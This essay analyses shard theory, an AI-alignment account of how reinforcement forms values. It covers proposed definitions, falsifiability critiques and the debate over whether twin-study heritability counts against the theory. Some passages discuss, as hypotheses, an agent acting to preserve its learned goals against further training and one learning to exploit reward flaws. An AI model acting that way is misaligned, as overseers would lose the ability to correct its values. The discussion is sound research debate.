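Another commenter in the thread pointed out that a utility function doesn't have to exist anywhere inside an agent. The agent only has to act consistently with one, just as classical mechanics conserves momentum even if objects carry labels with the wrong momentum. If so, a utility function is a summary of behavior and can't conflict with a claim about circuits. Turner replied that the post had discussed internal representations, so he was entitled to criticize those. The claim that an agent has shards instead of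 a utility function therefore has to be about its internals. Turner said in the same thread that he had proposed the maze project to make shard theory more precise, and that it had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of an agent with shards.

### Circuits that switch on separately

Chan had already supplied a toy model in a footnote. Each shard outputs one number, z, and the agent follows the advice of shard i with probability

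e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …).

Chan illustrated how shards that plan could crowd out shards that react by giving each shard a number. Two shards with equal numbers each determine the agent's choice half the time. If training raises one shard's number by 3, that shard determines the choice about 95 per cent of the time. A researcher could fit these numbers to an agent's choices, but the fit could never show that the agent has no shards. If a mouse goes for the cheese 70 per cent of the time and the corner 30 per cent, some pair of numbers will match those frequencies, whatever mechanism produces them.

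In a short 2024 LessWrong post, Turner offered a definition he called a semi-formalization. A policy has shards if it contains at least two "motivational circuits" that can activate independently of each other. More precisely, the network has to represent the activating contexts compositionally, as separate parts that can occur in any combination. People have shards by this definition, because they can want food and want to see their parents at the same time, and both wants can affect their plans. Turner thought the maze network also qualified, but that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a single reward signal, did not, and neither did a network with only one goal.

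A researcher can test whether a network meets this definition. In the mouse's network, she could turn the cheese circuit and the corner circuit on or off in all four combinations and check that each has its own effect regardless of the other's state. If she can find only one such circuit, or if switching one always switches the other, the network has no shards. The 2022 definition did not allow such a clear negative result. Turner's version also drops the condition on the past, so the network that learned by copying could have shards after all. As Turner noted, whether a policy has shards then depends on how it works inside, not on how it behaves.

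Turner himself saw several problems with the definition of a shard. He could not say what a motivational circuit was, and the obvious definitions seemed to include every network whose output ever varies. He also thought that the number of shards depended partly on the observer, who might model a person as having an ice cream shard and a cookie shard on one occasion and a single sweet-food shard on another.

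Turner's other worry was about geometry. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, usually look for concepts as directions in a layer's activity. Strictly independent directions have to be at right angles, so a layer whose activity consists of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 of them. Turner thought it obvious that a large network could have more shards than that, since networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. He therefore could not require strict independence, which made independence a matter of degree, and he did not say how much overlap would be too much.

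The mouse with the utility function passes the four-way test, even though Turner meant to exclude agents that maximize one utility function. If a researcher sets the value of the cheese to zero, the corner still attracts the mouse, and if she sets the value of the corner to zero, the cheese still does. Turner could answer that the two values never switch on or off, because both enter every decision. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a clear definition of "activate", which critics had been asking for since 2022.

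### Sorting the training updates

In 2025, Jacob Drori replaced each loose phrase in Pope and Turner's wording with something a programmer could compute, though he said his choices were somewhat arbitrary. He replaced "contextually activated computations" with directions in parameter space, which has one dimension for each of the network's adjustable numbers, and "similar reinforcement events" with clusters of similar training updates.

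Each step of reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters by a small amount, Δθ. Drori proposed collecting these changes and training a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each item in its data from only a few of them:

Δθ at step t ≈ f₁(t) · v₁ + f₂(t) · v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed pattern of changes to the network, and each f is the amount of that pattern in step t. For most patterns, f is zero at most steps. Drori would call each v a shard. Two steps that contain the same v count as similar reinforcement events, and a single step can contain several.

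Training steps that followed the mouse finding cheese close by might share one pattern, and those that followed a long run to the corner another. A researcher could add up the amounts of a pattern over training to see when that shard grew and which rewards strengthened it. She could also subtract the total from the finished network and see which behavior disappeared. Turner's 2024 definition supports neither analysis because it doesn't connect a shard to the rewards that formed it, which is the connection Pope and Turner set out to explain.

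The main practical obstacle is the size of the updates. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on a layer's activity, which might be a few thousand numbers at a time. An update to a network with a billion parameters has a billion numbers, so a dictionary of 10,000 such patterns would have ten trillion. Drori suggested working on a small part of the network, or training the autoencoder during the reinforcement learning so that only recent updates need storing. He also pointed to a method for compressing the dictionary.

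Drori also worried that no dictionary would rebuild the updates from a reasonably small number of patterns, say around 100 at a time. He had some reason for hope, because Mukherjee and colleagues had found in 2025 that reinforcement learning updates to language models are concentrated in relatively few neurons. Drori's worry is the most useful part of the proposal for a critic because it describes how the search could fail. If no dictionary can rebuild the updates from a few patterns, reinforcement did not build up separate pieces. If one pattern accounts for nearly all the updates, the network has one shard and the word adds little. Drori did not say how bad the reconstruction would have to be before he gave up on shards.

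He would also have needed a comparison, because a sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whatever data it is given. A fair test would run the same method on scrambled updates and check whether the real ones give better results. Researchers have raised similar doubts about ordinary uses of sparse autoencoders. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Anton Korznikov and colleagues with the question "Do SAEs beat random baselines?" in its title, and a 2025 conference paper titled "Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis". If a larger dictionary divides the same updates more finely, Turner's problem with the ice cream and the cookies comes back, and the number of shards depends on a setting the researcher chose.

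Drori's method also doesn't fully match the definition he started from. His patterns are rare among training updates, but they aren't necessarily active only in some contexts. A handful of updates might teach a language model to give shorter answers to everything. Drori would count the pattern they share as a shard, even though it would always be active. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, one of the methods he mentions for finding directions, comes closer on this point. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes it as splitting a network's parameters into components so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output. A component that matters on only some inputs is contextually activated in a fairly exact sense. There can also be as many components as parameters, so the limit that bothered Turner is much less of a problem. To satisfy both halves of the 2022 definition,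 a researcher would need to find patterns that are rare among the updates and also matter on only some inputs, and Drori did not propose checking for both.

No new definition seems to have appeared in 2026. Drori left people out because they seemed more complicated than artificial networks. No one can record the change in every connection of a baby's brain after a sip of juice, so his method cannot be used to look for shards in people, where Pope and Turner first described them.

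## Could shard theory explain any behaviour after the fact?

Anyone who explains a person's behavior by shards has to work backwards from the behavior, and critics suspect that this can be done for any behavior. Suppose a man who has given up drinking walks past his old bar every evening for a month, then one evening goes in and drinks until it closes. *Shard Theory*, David Udell's overview from August 2022, covers people like him. On its account, his other shards had formed a coalition that kept his alcohol-shard in check by steering him away from reminders of drink, but he came across a reminder anyway, which activated the alcohol-shard, and it took over. If he had walked past that evening too, one could say that the coalition was still in control, and if he had gone in and ordered a lemonade, that the alcohol-shard got him through the door but the coalition kept him from ordering alcohol.

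In its strongest form, the objection is that one can explain any act by positing a shard behind it, and any failure to act by positing a stronger opposing shard. If nothing limits the number of shards or their strengths, no behaviour can count against the theory. Popper made a similar objection to psychoanalysis. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives up his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain both, the first man by repression and the second by sublimation.

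Supporters of shard theory do sometimes reason like this. In the discussion of Udell's essay, one of them suggested that he might have a narrow value against taking COVID tests. He had once tested positive and realized that he would have to isolate alone. Because the test was part of the reason, he inferred that credit assignment had marked down the decision to take it. Unlike many explanations of this kind, his started from an event he knew had happened. But the same event could explain an enthusiasm for tests, if credit assignment had instead strengthened the thought that testing had protected his friends.

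Turner, commenting on the same essay, denied that "a shard made me do it" can explain any behavior you like. A shard activates in situations similar to those in which credit assignment strengthened it, so the theory rules out some behavior. How much it rules out depends on what it specifies in advance, and its supporters agree that several major questions are still open.

### Bids, planners and the missing middle

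Chan found no specific claims about what form a shard's bids take, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works or how the bids combine into an action. Suppose a small child is halfway between a juice box and a friendly adult, and her juice-shard bids 2 while her company-shard bids 1 (invented numbers). If the highest bid always wins, she goes for the juice every time. If her chance of choosing each option is proportional to its bid, she goes to the adult one time in three. If the planner looks for a plan that satisfies both shards, she picks up the juice and takes it to the adult. The same shards can therefore lead to three different behaviors, and an observer who has already watched the child can choose the rule that fits what she did.

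Pope and Turner wrote that the plan has to be coherent "somehow". They expected training to penalize a child who turns towards the juice, then back to the adult, then back to the juice again. Yet Chan, explaining how shard theory differs from the picture of a rational agent, gave almost the same behavior as an example of what a baby with these shards might do. He was not a member of Team Shard and warned that he might be misrepresenting its views, and Pope and Turner were describing a child who can already plan. Still, a careful reader expected the behavior that Pope and Turner expected training to remove. It would be hard to reach that expectation if the theory included a rule for combining bids.

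Udell's account of bargaining between shards leaves similar room to explain behavior after the fact. He thought that if a person's shards negotiated perfectly, their combined behavior would look much like maximizing one blended utility function. If they negotiated badly, he expected pathologies such as the drinker's. The account therefore fits both consistent and inconsistent people, unless someone can measure how well their shards negotiate without looking at how consistent they are, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.

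This freedom can let shard theory accommodate criticism as well as behavior. In a later discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a commenter objected that the shard picture would not last, because a shard that pursued its goal more strategically than the rest would eventually seize control. The commenter then noticed that Chan had listed "agentic shards will seize power" among the theory's own theses, and was no longer sure that this was an objection. The commenter concluded that shard theory "isn't wrong but it's incomplete" in important ways, and that people's uses of it had probably caused more mistakes than progress.

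Udell himself was most troubled by credit assignment. As people grow older and wiser, they get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any fresh punishment. In shard theory, though, reinforcement comes from crude circuits specified by genes. Udell's example is a circuit that strengthens whatever computations became active in the last 30 seconds. Such a circuit can't use a person's improved understanding, so wisdom shouldn't affect which shards grow. He guessed that shards might influence the brain's self-supervised learning, for instance by keeping certain thoughts out of mind so that the learning process can't strengthen them, but he called this underexplained. Turner wrote that he "fervently" wished he knew what was going on, and suspected that people build sophisticated credit assignment on top of a crude inborn version.

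Udell wrote that puzzles like this one "might well falsify the theory", which counts against the strongest form of the charge, since supporters of a theory that explained everything equally easily would have no awkward cases to report. But Udell was willing to reconsider whether a case was awkward. In another of his examples, a student turns down the best law school that accepts her because she expects it to feed an egotistical streak that she dislikes. He explained that her other shards foresee the egotistical shard being heavily reinforced and use their combined influence to veto the plan. A commenter asked how this differed from the wise person learning from an old mistake, since in both cases the person's model of the consequences has improved. Udell replied that if the two were the same, there was no mystery for shard theory. He added that maybe he should "deny the evidence" and claim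 that people can't uproot their values just by sitting and reflecting, though he was unsure.

Any of these answers might be right, and Udell was thinking aloud in a comment thread. But he considered adding a mechanism, reclassifying the case and denying that it happens, and he did not say what discovery about reflection would make him give up the theory.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent with a single fixed utility function would also avoid the law school, because changed goals would make it worse at achieving its present ones. The same objection applies to Udell's explanation of why most people avoid heroin. Both cases count against the idea that people simply want reward, as the commenter accepted, but neither is a reason to prefer a coalition of shards to one stable goal.

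Another gap in shard theory is how the simplest shards become the most sophisticated ones. When Ngo complained in 2024 that shard theorists neglected how goal-directed agents arise, a commenter, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, was less negative but agreed about the gap. Shard theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. The commenter wanted to know what happens in between. He thought the great unknown about advanced AI was already how a bundle of rules of thumb becomes a rational agent, and that shard theory had reproduced this problem on a smaller scale within a single mind.

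Turner replied by quoting the one step he and Pope had described. Once a baby can predict the effects of its movements, reward can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make it", and that is the beginning of planning. He said he had other, unpublished models and was trying to write pseudocode for how shards plan reflectively.

No one has specified what training turns a reflexive shard into one that plans, or roughly when, so anyone explaining behaviour after the fact can pick whichever description fits. If a woman eats a doughnut without thinking, they can call her doughnut-shard a reflex, and if she finds an excuse to walk home past the bakery, they can call it a planner. Both descriptions may be true of different people at different times, but the theory ought to determine which one applies.

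### Choices left to the trainer

The same gaps affect people who want to use shard theory to build a safe AI. Turner's 2022 post about diamonds sketches a training scheme in which an agent gets a reward for approaching a diamond and a penalty for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. He hoped that only the agent's concept of a diamond would separate the two groups, so that reward would build a shard around that concept. In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, considered a version of this plan that aims at human values instead of diamonds, and listed the choices that the theory leaves to the trainer.

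One is the order and difficulty of the training tasks. If all the environments are simple, the agent will learn rules that never need to refer to people. If they get hard too quickly, training may fail, or the agent may learn something that is better than nothing but not what anyone intended. Steiner's example was a beginner who plays chess only against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and gets a reward for each piece captured. The beginner would learn to capture pieces but never learn to win.

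The trainer might also reward kindness to individuals or to groups, over a short period or a long one, and might include or omit moral dilemmas. Steiner expected each choice to produce different shards.

Steiner was most worried about timing. At some point the agent will understand its own training well enough to protect the values it has, much as a person avoids heroin because she knows what it would do to her. If that happens too early, the agent locks in crude goals, and if it happens too late, the agent has already learned to exploit flaws in the reward. He did not know how a trainer would pick the right moment or bring it about.

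Turner disliked the original title, which said that shard-based alignment "requires magic". Steiner used "magic" to mean steps that people don't yet know how to carry out, but Turner thought readers would take it to mean a miracle, and Steiner eventually changed the title. On the substance, Turner replied that he had already listed many of these questions and had called for research on how training schedules shape what agents learn. He doubted that there was one narrow band of good schedules with bad ones on either side. He also thought it quite plausible that nobody needed to settle the parameters, because agents might robustly pick up many values, including some that involve caring about people.

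Steiner asked how anyone would learn that this was true. Turner answered that it could be true without his knowing it, and that he had not claimed to be confident of it. Steiner accepted the distinction but still expected a trainer who just went ahead to fail. He argued that even if some way of setting the parameters makes the plan easy, trainers don't yet have the concepts to recognize it, and some of the choices they make without those concepts will make the plan fail.

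Turner's claim that values form robustly is also the best available reply to the charge that shard theory can fit anything, because it would turn the theory's free parameters into a prediction. If the claim is right, quite different training schedules should produce agents with much the same broad values, and an experiment could show that they don't. But Chan listed as one of the theory's theses that an agent's final values depend heavily on the path its training takes. The two claims are compatible if a few broad values form on almost any path and the rest depend on the details. Shard theorists would then have to name the broad values in advance, because otherwise they could explain any agreement between two agents by robustness and any disagreement by path.

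Chan gave a small example of how networks trained in the same way can turn out differently. Researchers had trained four copies of a small network to do addition on a clock face, with the same data and settings but different random starting points. The networks did the addition using wave patterns of particular frequencies, but the frequencies differed between copies. Three copies used four frequencies each, and the other used three. An agent's shards may vary as much under the same reward history, in which case even a complete record of its training would not determine them.

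A commenter who called himself a big fan of shard-based alignment thought Steiner was overstating the problem. He argued that almost any set of values friendly to people would do, and that trainers could work out the details during training. He also gave himself as an example of a reflective agent whose values had not locked in. Steiner didn't accept that what happens in one human will happen by default in future AI systems. He said he would be surprised, and even more interested, if the commenter's experiments could predict when an agent will start acting to preserve its own goals.

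Shard theory's explanations of human behaviour also have free parameters. Most people say they would refuse direct stimulation of their brain's reward circuits, although they know how rewarding it would be. One supporter explained that people form their first shards in childhood, when they have few chances to try it, and that these shards later oppose it. He thought this explanation was better than its rivals but obviously incomplete without an account of the parameters that genes can adjust.

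### A mouse with one adjustable number

A small model with invented numbers shows what it would take to remove this freedom. A mouse comes to a junction with cheese down one side. Let p be the probability that it turns towards the cheese, and let a be the activation of its cheese-shard, so that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3a − 1.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of turning, which is zero when the mouse is equally likely to turn or not and positive when turning is more likely. An inactive shard (a = 0) gives p = 0.27, and a fully active one (a = 1) gives p = 0.88.

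A researcher who can choose the activation *a* after watching the mouse can fit any result. If the mouse turns 70 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 0.85, and she reports an activation of 0.62. If it turns 20 per cent of the time, the log-odds are −1.39 and she needs an activation of −0.13, which she can describe as a cheese-shard bidding slightly against the cheese. If a colleague objects that activations can't be negative, she can add a second shard that dislikes narrow corridors.

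Now suppose that she has to work out a from the mouse's history, by a rule that she writes down first:

a = exp(−d/5)

Here d is the distance, in squares, between the cheese and the nearest place where the mouse found cheese during training.

| Distance d | Activation a | Probability of turning towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

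A mouse that turns 70 per cent of the time now fits the model only if the cheese is about 2.4 squares from a familiar place. A mouse that turns 20 per cent of the time doesn't fit at any distance, because the model's probability of turning never drops below 27 per cent. If mice turned more often as the cheese got further from familiar places, the model would be wrong. The researcher can still adjust the 3, the 1 and the 5, but three observations are enough to set them, and every observation after that can contradict the model. When a was free, she could choose a new value of it to fit each new observation.

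Shard theorists do have a rule of this general kind. When Udell and Noosphere89 describe how reinforcement strengthens a shard, they limit the effect to "similar cognitive inputs" but don't define "similar". If the researcher can decide afterwards which situations were similar, d is as free as a was. Turner has also treated the shape of the curve as an open question. In the diamond post he guessed that the value a trainer wants weakens fairly smoothly as the trainer makes more mistakes with the reward. In the discussion he suggested that the strength might change linearly with the proportion of mistakes and exponentially with the distance between concepts. He was surprised that other people seemed to have firm opinions on a question he assumed they had never considered.

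Work on animals suggests that the shape matters. Pigeons that get food for pecking at a light of one color will also peck at other colors, but less as the colors differ more, roughly as in the table. If they have also learned that a slightly different color brings no food, they peck most at a color they have never been rewarded for, on the opposite side of the rewarded color from the unrewarded one. So the simple rule fails for these pigeons. In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed that the effects of rewarded and unrewarded experience both spread to similar cases, and that the second subtracts from the first. His rule implies this shift, which experimenters demonstrated in pigeons in 1959. A shard theorist could adopt Spence's rule, but it doesn't follow from the idea of a shard.

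### The lab coat and the chihuahua

Turner used obedience to show how shard theory constrains what we should expect. Experimenters have got people to follow cruel orders by putting an authoritative man in a lab coat in charge, not by showing them bright blue paintings or a dog. He was presumably thinking of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Turner attributed the result to shards for deference and for keeping social relations smooth, which past reward had strengthened most in similar situations. He wrote that shard theory "would be surprised" by normal people becoming particularly deferential around chihuahuas.

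He is right that this rules something out. If most people became meek at the sight of a small dog, that would count against the theory, because hardly anyone gets rewarded for deferring to one. The prediction assumes that a learned response appears in situations like those in which reward strengthened it, and that people mostly get rewarded for deference around people such as parents, teachers and doctors.

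The general principle is much older than shard theory. Spence and Pavlov both described it, and Pavlov's dogs responded to tones like the one that had signalled food. A commenter on *The shard theory of human values* made the same point about neural networks. He thought the baby's brain in that post looked much like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which has separate parts that represent the board, choose moves and estimate how good a position is. Pope and Turner seemed to him to have replaced the last part with a collection of shards. Neural networks often depend heavily on context, and he expected AlphaGo's evaluating network to do the same. He could not see what the shards predicted beyond what already followed from the brain being a neural network.

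Accounts without learned shards also predict the lab coat case correctly. A person with a single goal, such as staying out of trouble, would obey someone who seems to be in charge and ignore a chihuahua. So would a person who had inherited a tendency to defer to high-status members of her own species.

Turner expected people to say "duh" to his example, but argued that the contrast still needs explaining. Anyone who says that people just have odd values, he said, still has to explain how learning within a lifetime made them odd in that particular way. An obvious fact can need explaining, but several theories explain this one. Requiring an explanation based on learning within a lifetime is more distinctive, because it leaves out the inherited tendency. Chan made the same distinction, saying that on shard theory a baby has no built-in "listen to authority" shard and has to learn one.

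Shard theory is closer than it first appears to Steven Byrnes's account, with which Chan had contrasted it. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part that steers it. He replied that he more or less agreed that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are inborn. He suspected that some simple innate reactions contribute to status hierarchies, but he didn't know what they were, and he thought a child could learn through ordinary reinforcement not to cross a bigger child.

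Milgram's variations come closer to a test, because they changed the situation by degrees. In one of the standard versions, 26 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. When an ordinary man gave the orders instead of the experimenter, only 4 of 20 did. We would expect this pattern if obedience falls as the situation becomes less like those in which deference was rewarded. But Milgram published these results decades before anyone wrote about shards, and theories of authority explain them too.

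A shard theorist would need to know the participants' histories to make a risky prediction. Nobody measured how often each of them had been rewarded for deferring, or to whom. Turner assumes that deference was reinforced most around people like the experimenter. This is reasonable, but part of the reason to believe it is that people do defer to such figures. A better test would find people whose histories differ in a known way, such as children whose parents consistently reward them for arguing with adults, and forecast how much less they will defer to a stranger in a lab coat. Even a successful forecast would mostly support the general principle, which the rival theories share.

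Without such records, a shard theorist can fit an explanation to almost any single case. If a woman did become meek around chihuahuas, the theorist could suggest that she had a strict grandmother who always kept one on her lap. That would be a good explanation if her family remembered the grandmother and the dog, but if they didn't, the theorist could say that this happened too early for anyone to remember. Turner protected himself a little by writing "normal people", which allows for individuals with unusual histories.

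The charge that shard theory could explain any behaviour after the fact is much weaker for artificial networks, because a developer can log every reward and update instead of guessing at the learning history. A shard theorist still has to decide which computations the updates strengthened and which new situations count as similar, but a researcher can write down a rule for both before testing the trained network. With people, a shard theorist is still tempted to adjust the unseen history to fit the behaviour, especially when a value runs in families, because they can always say that relatives inherit similar reward circuits and therefore learn similar things.

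## Does the heritability of human values count against it?

Someone who uses shard theory to explain a person's behavior can usually adjust their account of that person's learning history to fit, because nobody recorded it. In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, challenged the theory with decades of twin studies, which its supporters could not adjust. In *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022) he argued that Pope and Turner had revived the "blank slate", the view that people inherit little more than a few drives and an ability to learn. He mainly disputed their assumption that the cortex starts life with roughly random local wiring.

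### What a heritability figure measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes:

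heritability = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here r is the correlation between twins, which is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they match perfectly. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some measure of religiosity and fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is 0.4. The method attributes the remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation to their shared upbringing, and the last 0.4 of the variation to whatever makes identical twins differ, including questionnaire errors.

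The formula assumes that families don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait, and that parents are no more alike on it than two strangers. The second assumption is doubtful for values, because people tend to marry others who share their religion and politics. This makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the formula assumes, so it underestimates heritability.

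A heritability of 0.4 doesn't mean that genes produce 40 per cent of anyone's religion. A critic in the discussion of Miller's essay quoted the example of feet. Genes are responsible for almost everyone being born with two, but the heritability of the number of feet is close to zero because most people who lack a foot lost it in an accident. Traits are also often heritable only because genes affect something else. Another commenter observed that playing basketball seems to be heritable, perhaps only because height is. The figures also depend on the population. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they would not detect a cultural influence that moved everyone's values in the same direction.

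Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, deny that heritability is even the variance explained by genes, and call it a "correlative value". When a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the statistic could not support Miller's conclusions, Miller asked what other measure of genetic influence he should use, and the critic did not have one ready. Miller's argument requires only that genetic differences between people make some difference to what they value.

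### The evidence against a blank slate

Miller started from a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49 per cent. He put the heritability of political values and of the five main personality traits at about 40 per cent each. He also listed studies that had found genetic influence on religiosity, vegetarianism, food preferences, attitudes to dishonesty, sexual jealousy and investment biases. He added that shared upbringing seemed to matter little for many of these, though he was less confident of estimates from single, unreplicated papers.

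His average is right, but he overstated how little upbringing matters. The same meta-analysis attributed about 17 per cent of the variation to shared environment, on average across all traits. Adoption studies give better evidence on political values, because adoptive parents pass on no genes to their children. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They found that both genes and the home environment the parents provided contributed to most of the seven political attitudes they measured. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and parents' influence mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. Shard theory still has to explain a large genetic contribution.

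Miller also argued that if shard theory were right, heritability should fall as people grow up, because he took the theory to mean that genes set up the reward system before birth and only experience shapes values afterwards. The heritability of intelligence instead rises, from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found a similar rise for children's helpfulness between the ages of two and seven. Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain had strongly influenced Pope and Turner, was not surprised by this, because similar people gradually find their way to similar lives. He imagined a girl whose inborn reward circuitry would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who never hears any in her sheltered childhood. She adopts them when she meets them as an adult.

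That explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the result was known. If heritability had fallen with age, a shard theorist could have said that each year of reinforcement makes people's histories more different. The theory therefore made no risky prediction about how heritability changes with age.

Miller's third piece of evidence was brain-imaging studies that found genetic influence on the connections between regions throughout the cortex. He took them to contradict the assumption of random wiring. Byrnes answered that the assumption is about local wiring. The designer of an image-recognition network decides which layers connect to which but sets the strength of each connection at random, so the network still has to learn everything it knows about images. Genes may likewise determine which regions connect without determining what each region learns. The imaging studies measured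 the large-scale layout, so they don't test Pope and Turner's assumption.

### Reaching a concept that does not exist yet

Turner had argued in July 2022 that genes could not specify most values directly. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, she can't write code that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees. Similarly, the genome can't contain instructions for a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death, because where in the brain the concept will form isn't fixed in advance. Turner said the same about thoughts of one's family, of sunk costs, and of another person's higher status.

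He accepted that genes could hardwire responses to sensory input, since the nerve cells leaving the eye are in predictable places. For example, genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward.

Miller thought this was a misunderstanding of evolution. Genes that build a slightly better heart spread without anyone scanning a finished heart and copying its design back into DNA, and he saw no reason to think fear of death was different. A commenter, apparently Charlie Steiner, replied that nobody doubted that evolution could favor people who avoid death, and that the question was what the genes build when it does. Babies can blink from birth, so genes presumably build a circuit for blinking. But nobody is born wanting dollar bills, and genes can influence that desire only through a long process of learning.

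Turner never claimed to have proved that genes cannot reach concepts such as "other people" directly. He first put the chance that they do at less than 4 per cent, raised it to about 8 per cent after talking to Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3 per cent after reading a 1950s critique of the idea of instinct.

Several readers of Turner's essay suggested ways round the obstacle. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows whatever large thing moves near it, usually its mother, and its brain then learns to recognize her. So a crude inborn detector can pick out a concept that the chick has yet to learn. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that animals had systems for regulating hunger and fear long before they had a cortex. On his account, the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so the thought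 of a dangerous man with a weapon automatically triggers the older system's fear chemistry. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes reach abstract concepts this way.

Ngo complained that a method one person calls roundabout might be what another calls direct specification. In a separate exchange, a commenter asked Turner how he defined "directly specified", and he replied that he wished he had been more explicit. He would not count a sunk-cost bias as directly specified if the genes supplied only the brain's overall layout, the reward circuitry and the settings for learning, and the bias then developed in nearly everyone. The commenter still thought the concept was ill-defined. Turner's distinction is usable, but it concerns the route from gene to value, which twin studies can't reveal.

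### Heritable without a gene for it

Turner had encountered the heritability objection before Miller published it. A commenter on *The shard theory of human values* wrote that political attitudes are heritable, although he agreed that the brain contains no inborn version of "Democrat" or "Republican". Turner replied with the example of mathematical skill, which seemed to be heritable according to a paper he looked up. He inferred that genes probably don't contain the skill itself, since our ancestors had no need for algebra. He suggested that genes might set better learning parameters, such as how fast connections change, in the brain regions that usually end up handling mathematics. Or they might alter how neurons in those regions first connect. He expected the heritability of biases to have similar explanations.

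A little arithmetic shows that this works for values too. Let the strength of a child's juice-shard, V, be how rewarding she finds sugar, s, multiplied by how often she has had juice, n. Then

ln V = ln s + ln n

Suppose her genes determine s, chance determines n separately for each child, and s accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in ln V. Identical twins then correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins at 0.2, so the twin formula gives a heritability of 0.4. In this case, love of juice is as heritable as political values are in Miller's survey, even though no gene refers to juice. Children with the same genes would have no juice-shard in a town where nobody sells juice.

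So Miller's figures are compatible with Turner's account. Shard theorists did not invent this reply to answer Miller, since Turner's July essay had already listed reinforcement learning systems and "regional learning hyperparameters" among the things that genes specify. Values would then be heritable if these settings and reward circuits differ between people for genetic reasons, which hardly anyone would dispute. By Lakatos's standard this is a legitimate use of the protective belt.

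But the evidence doesn't support the theory either. Pope wrote to Miller that, as a rough guess, genes explain about half the variation in a trait, values included, but that he did not think shard theory strongly predicted any particular level. He thought it probably ruled out "extreme levels of genetic determinism", and did not say how high heritability would have to be to count as extreme. Since the theory is compatible with heritabilities of both 0.2 and 0.7, a finding of 0.4 would neither confirm nor refute it.

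Miller's mistake is understandable, because Pope and Turner had described values as growing out of "crude" reward circuitry, and Pope accepted that they should have been clearer. Byrnes also disliked the word. He guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inborn reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe an adult's desires. If the circuitry is more intricate, genes can shape more of human values without specifying a concept, and shard theory becomes harder to distinguish from the evolutionary psychology that Miller prefers.

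Turner said that if the assumption about the cortex were false, he would suspect that evolution had found other complicated ways to give people values, and he would put less weight on the rest of his and Pope's account. But he did not think the rest depended on that assumption, and he wrote in a footnote to his July essay that genes might be unable to reach values even if the cortex isn't learned from scratch.

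### Findings that could separate the accounts

If genes influence values only through reward circuitry, the senses and learning, the heritability of specific opinions should mostly disappear once researchers control for general traits such as fearfulness and curiosity. Views on the death penalty might be heritable because those traits are, but little genetic influence specific to the death penalty should remain. If genes specify the content of some values, a good deal of opinion-specific influence should remain.

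Some of this evidence exists. In a German study published in 2012, Christian Kandler and colleagues examined two political attitudes, acceptance of inequality and resistance to change, in twins and their relatives. Genetic differences in personality accounted for a substantial proportion of the genetic differences in these attitudes. In 2024, Tobias Edwards and colleagues found that genetic scores for cognitive performance and education also predicted social liberalism and authoritarianism, even between members of the same family. In both studies, general traits accounted for some of the genetic influence, as Turner would expect, but neither study shows that they account for all of it. Five personality scales also measure reward circuitry poorly, so a shard theorist could attribute the rest to a sensitivity that nobody had measured. To prevent this, shard theorists would have to list the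 general traits before seeing the data.

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed looking for a gene whose only visible effect is to change how its carriers think about something specific, such as seeking power. Finding one would suggest that genes have fine control over concepts, even if the control is indirect. Pope replied that he and Turner accepted that genes can affect how much people seek power, and wanted to know the mechanism. He did not say whether such a gene would count against their view.

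The evidence so far slightly favors Turner. Miller's survey reports that thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, influence any one trait, and that each gene influences many traits. The same is true of height, so this pattern is weak evidence about concepts. When questioned, Miller also conceded that there were no very good genome-wide studies of political, religious or moral values yet. The studies he did cite covered risk tolerance, impatience for rewards, antisocial behavior, cannabis use and sexual orientation. These are the easiest cases for shard theory to explain, because inherited differences in reward circuitry could plausibly produce differences in each of them.

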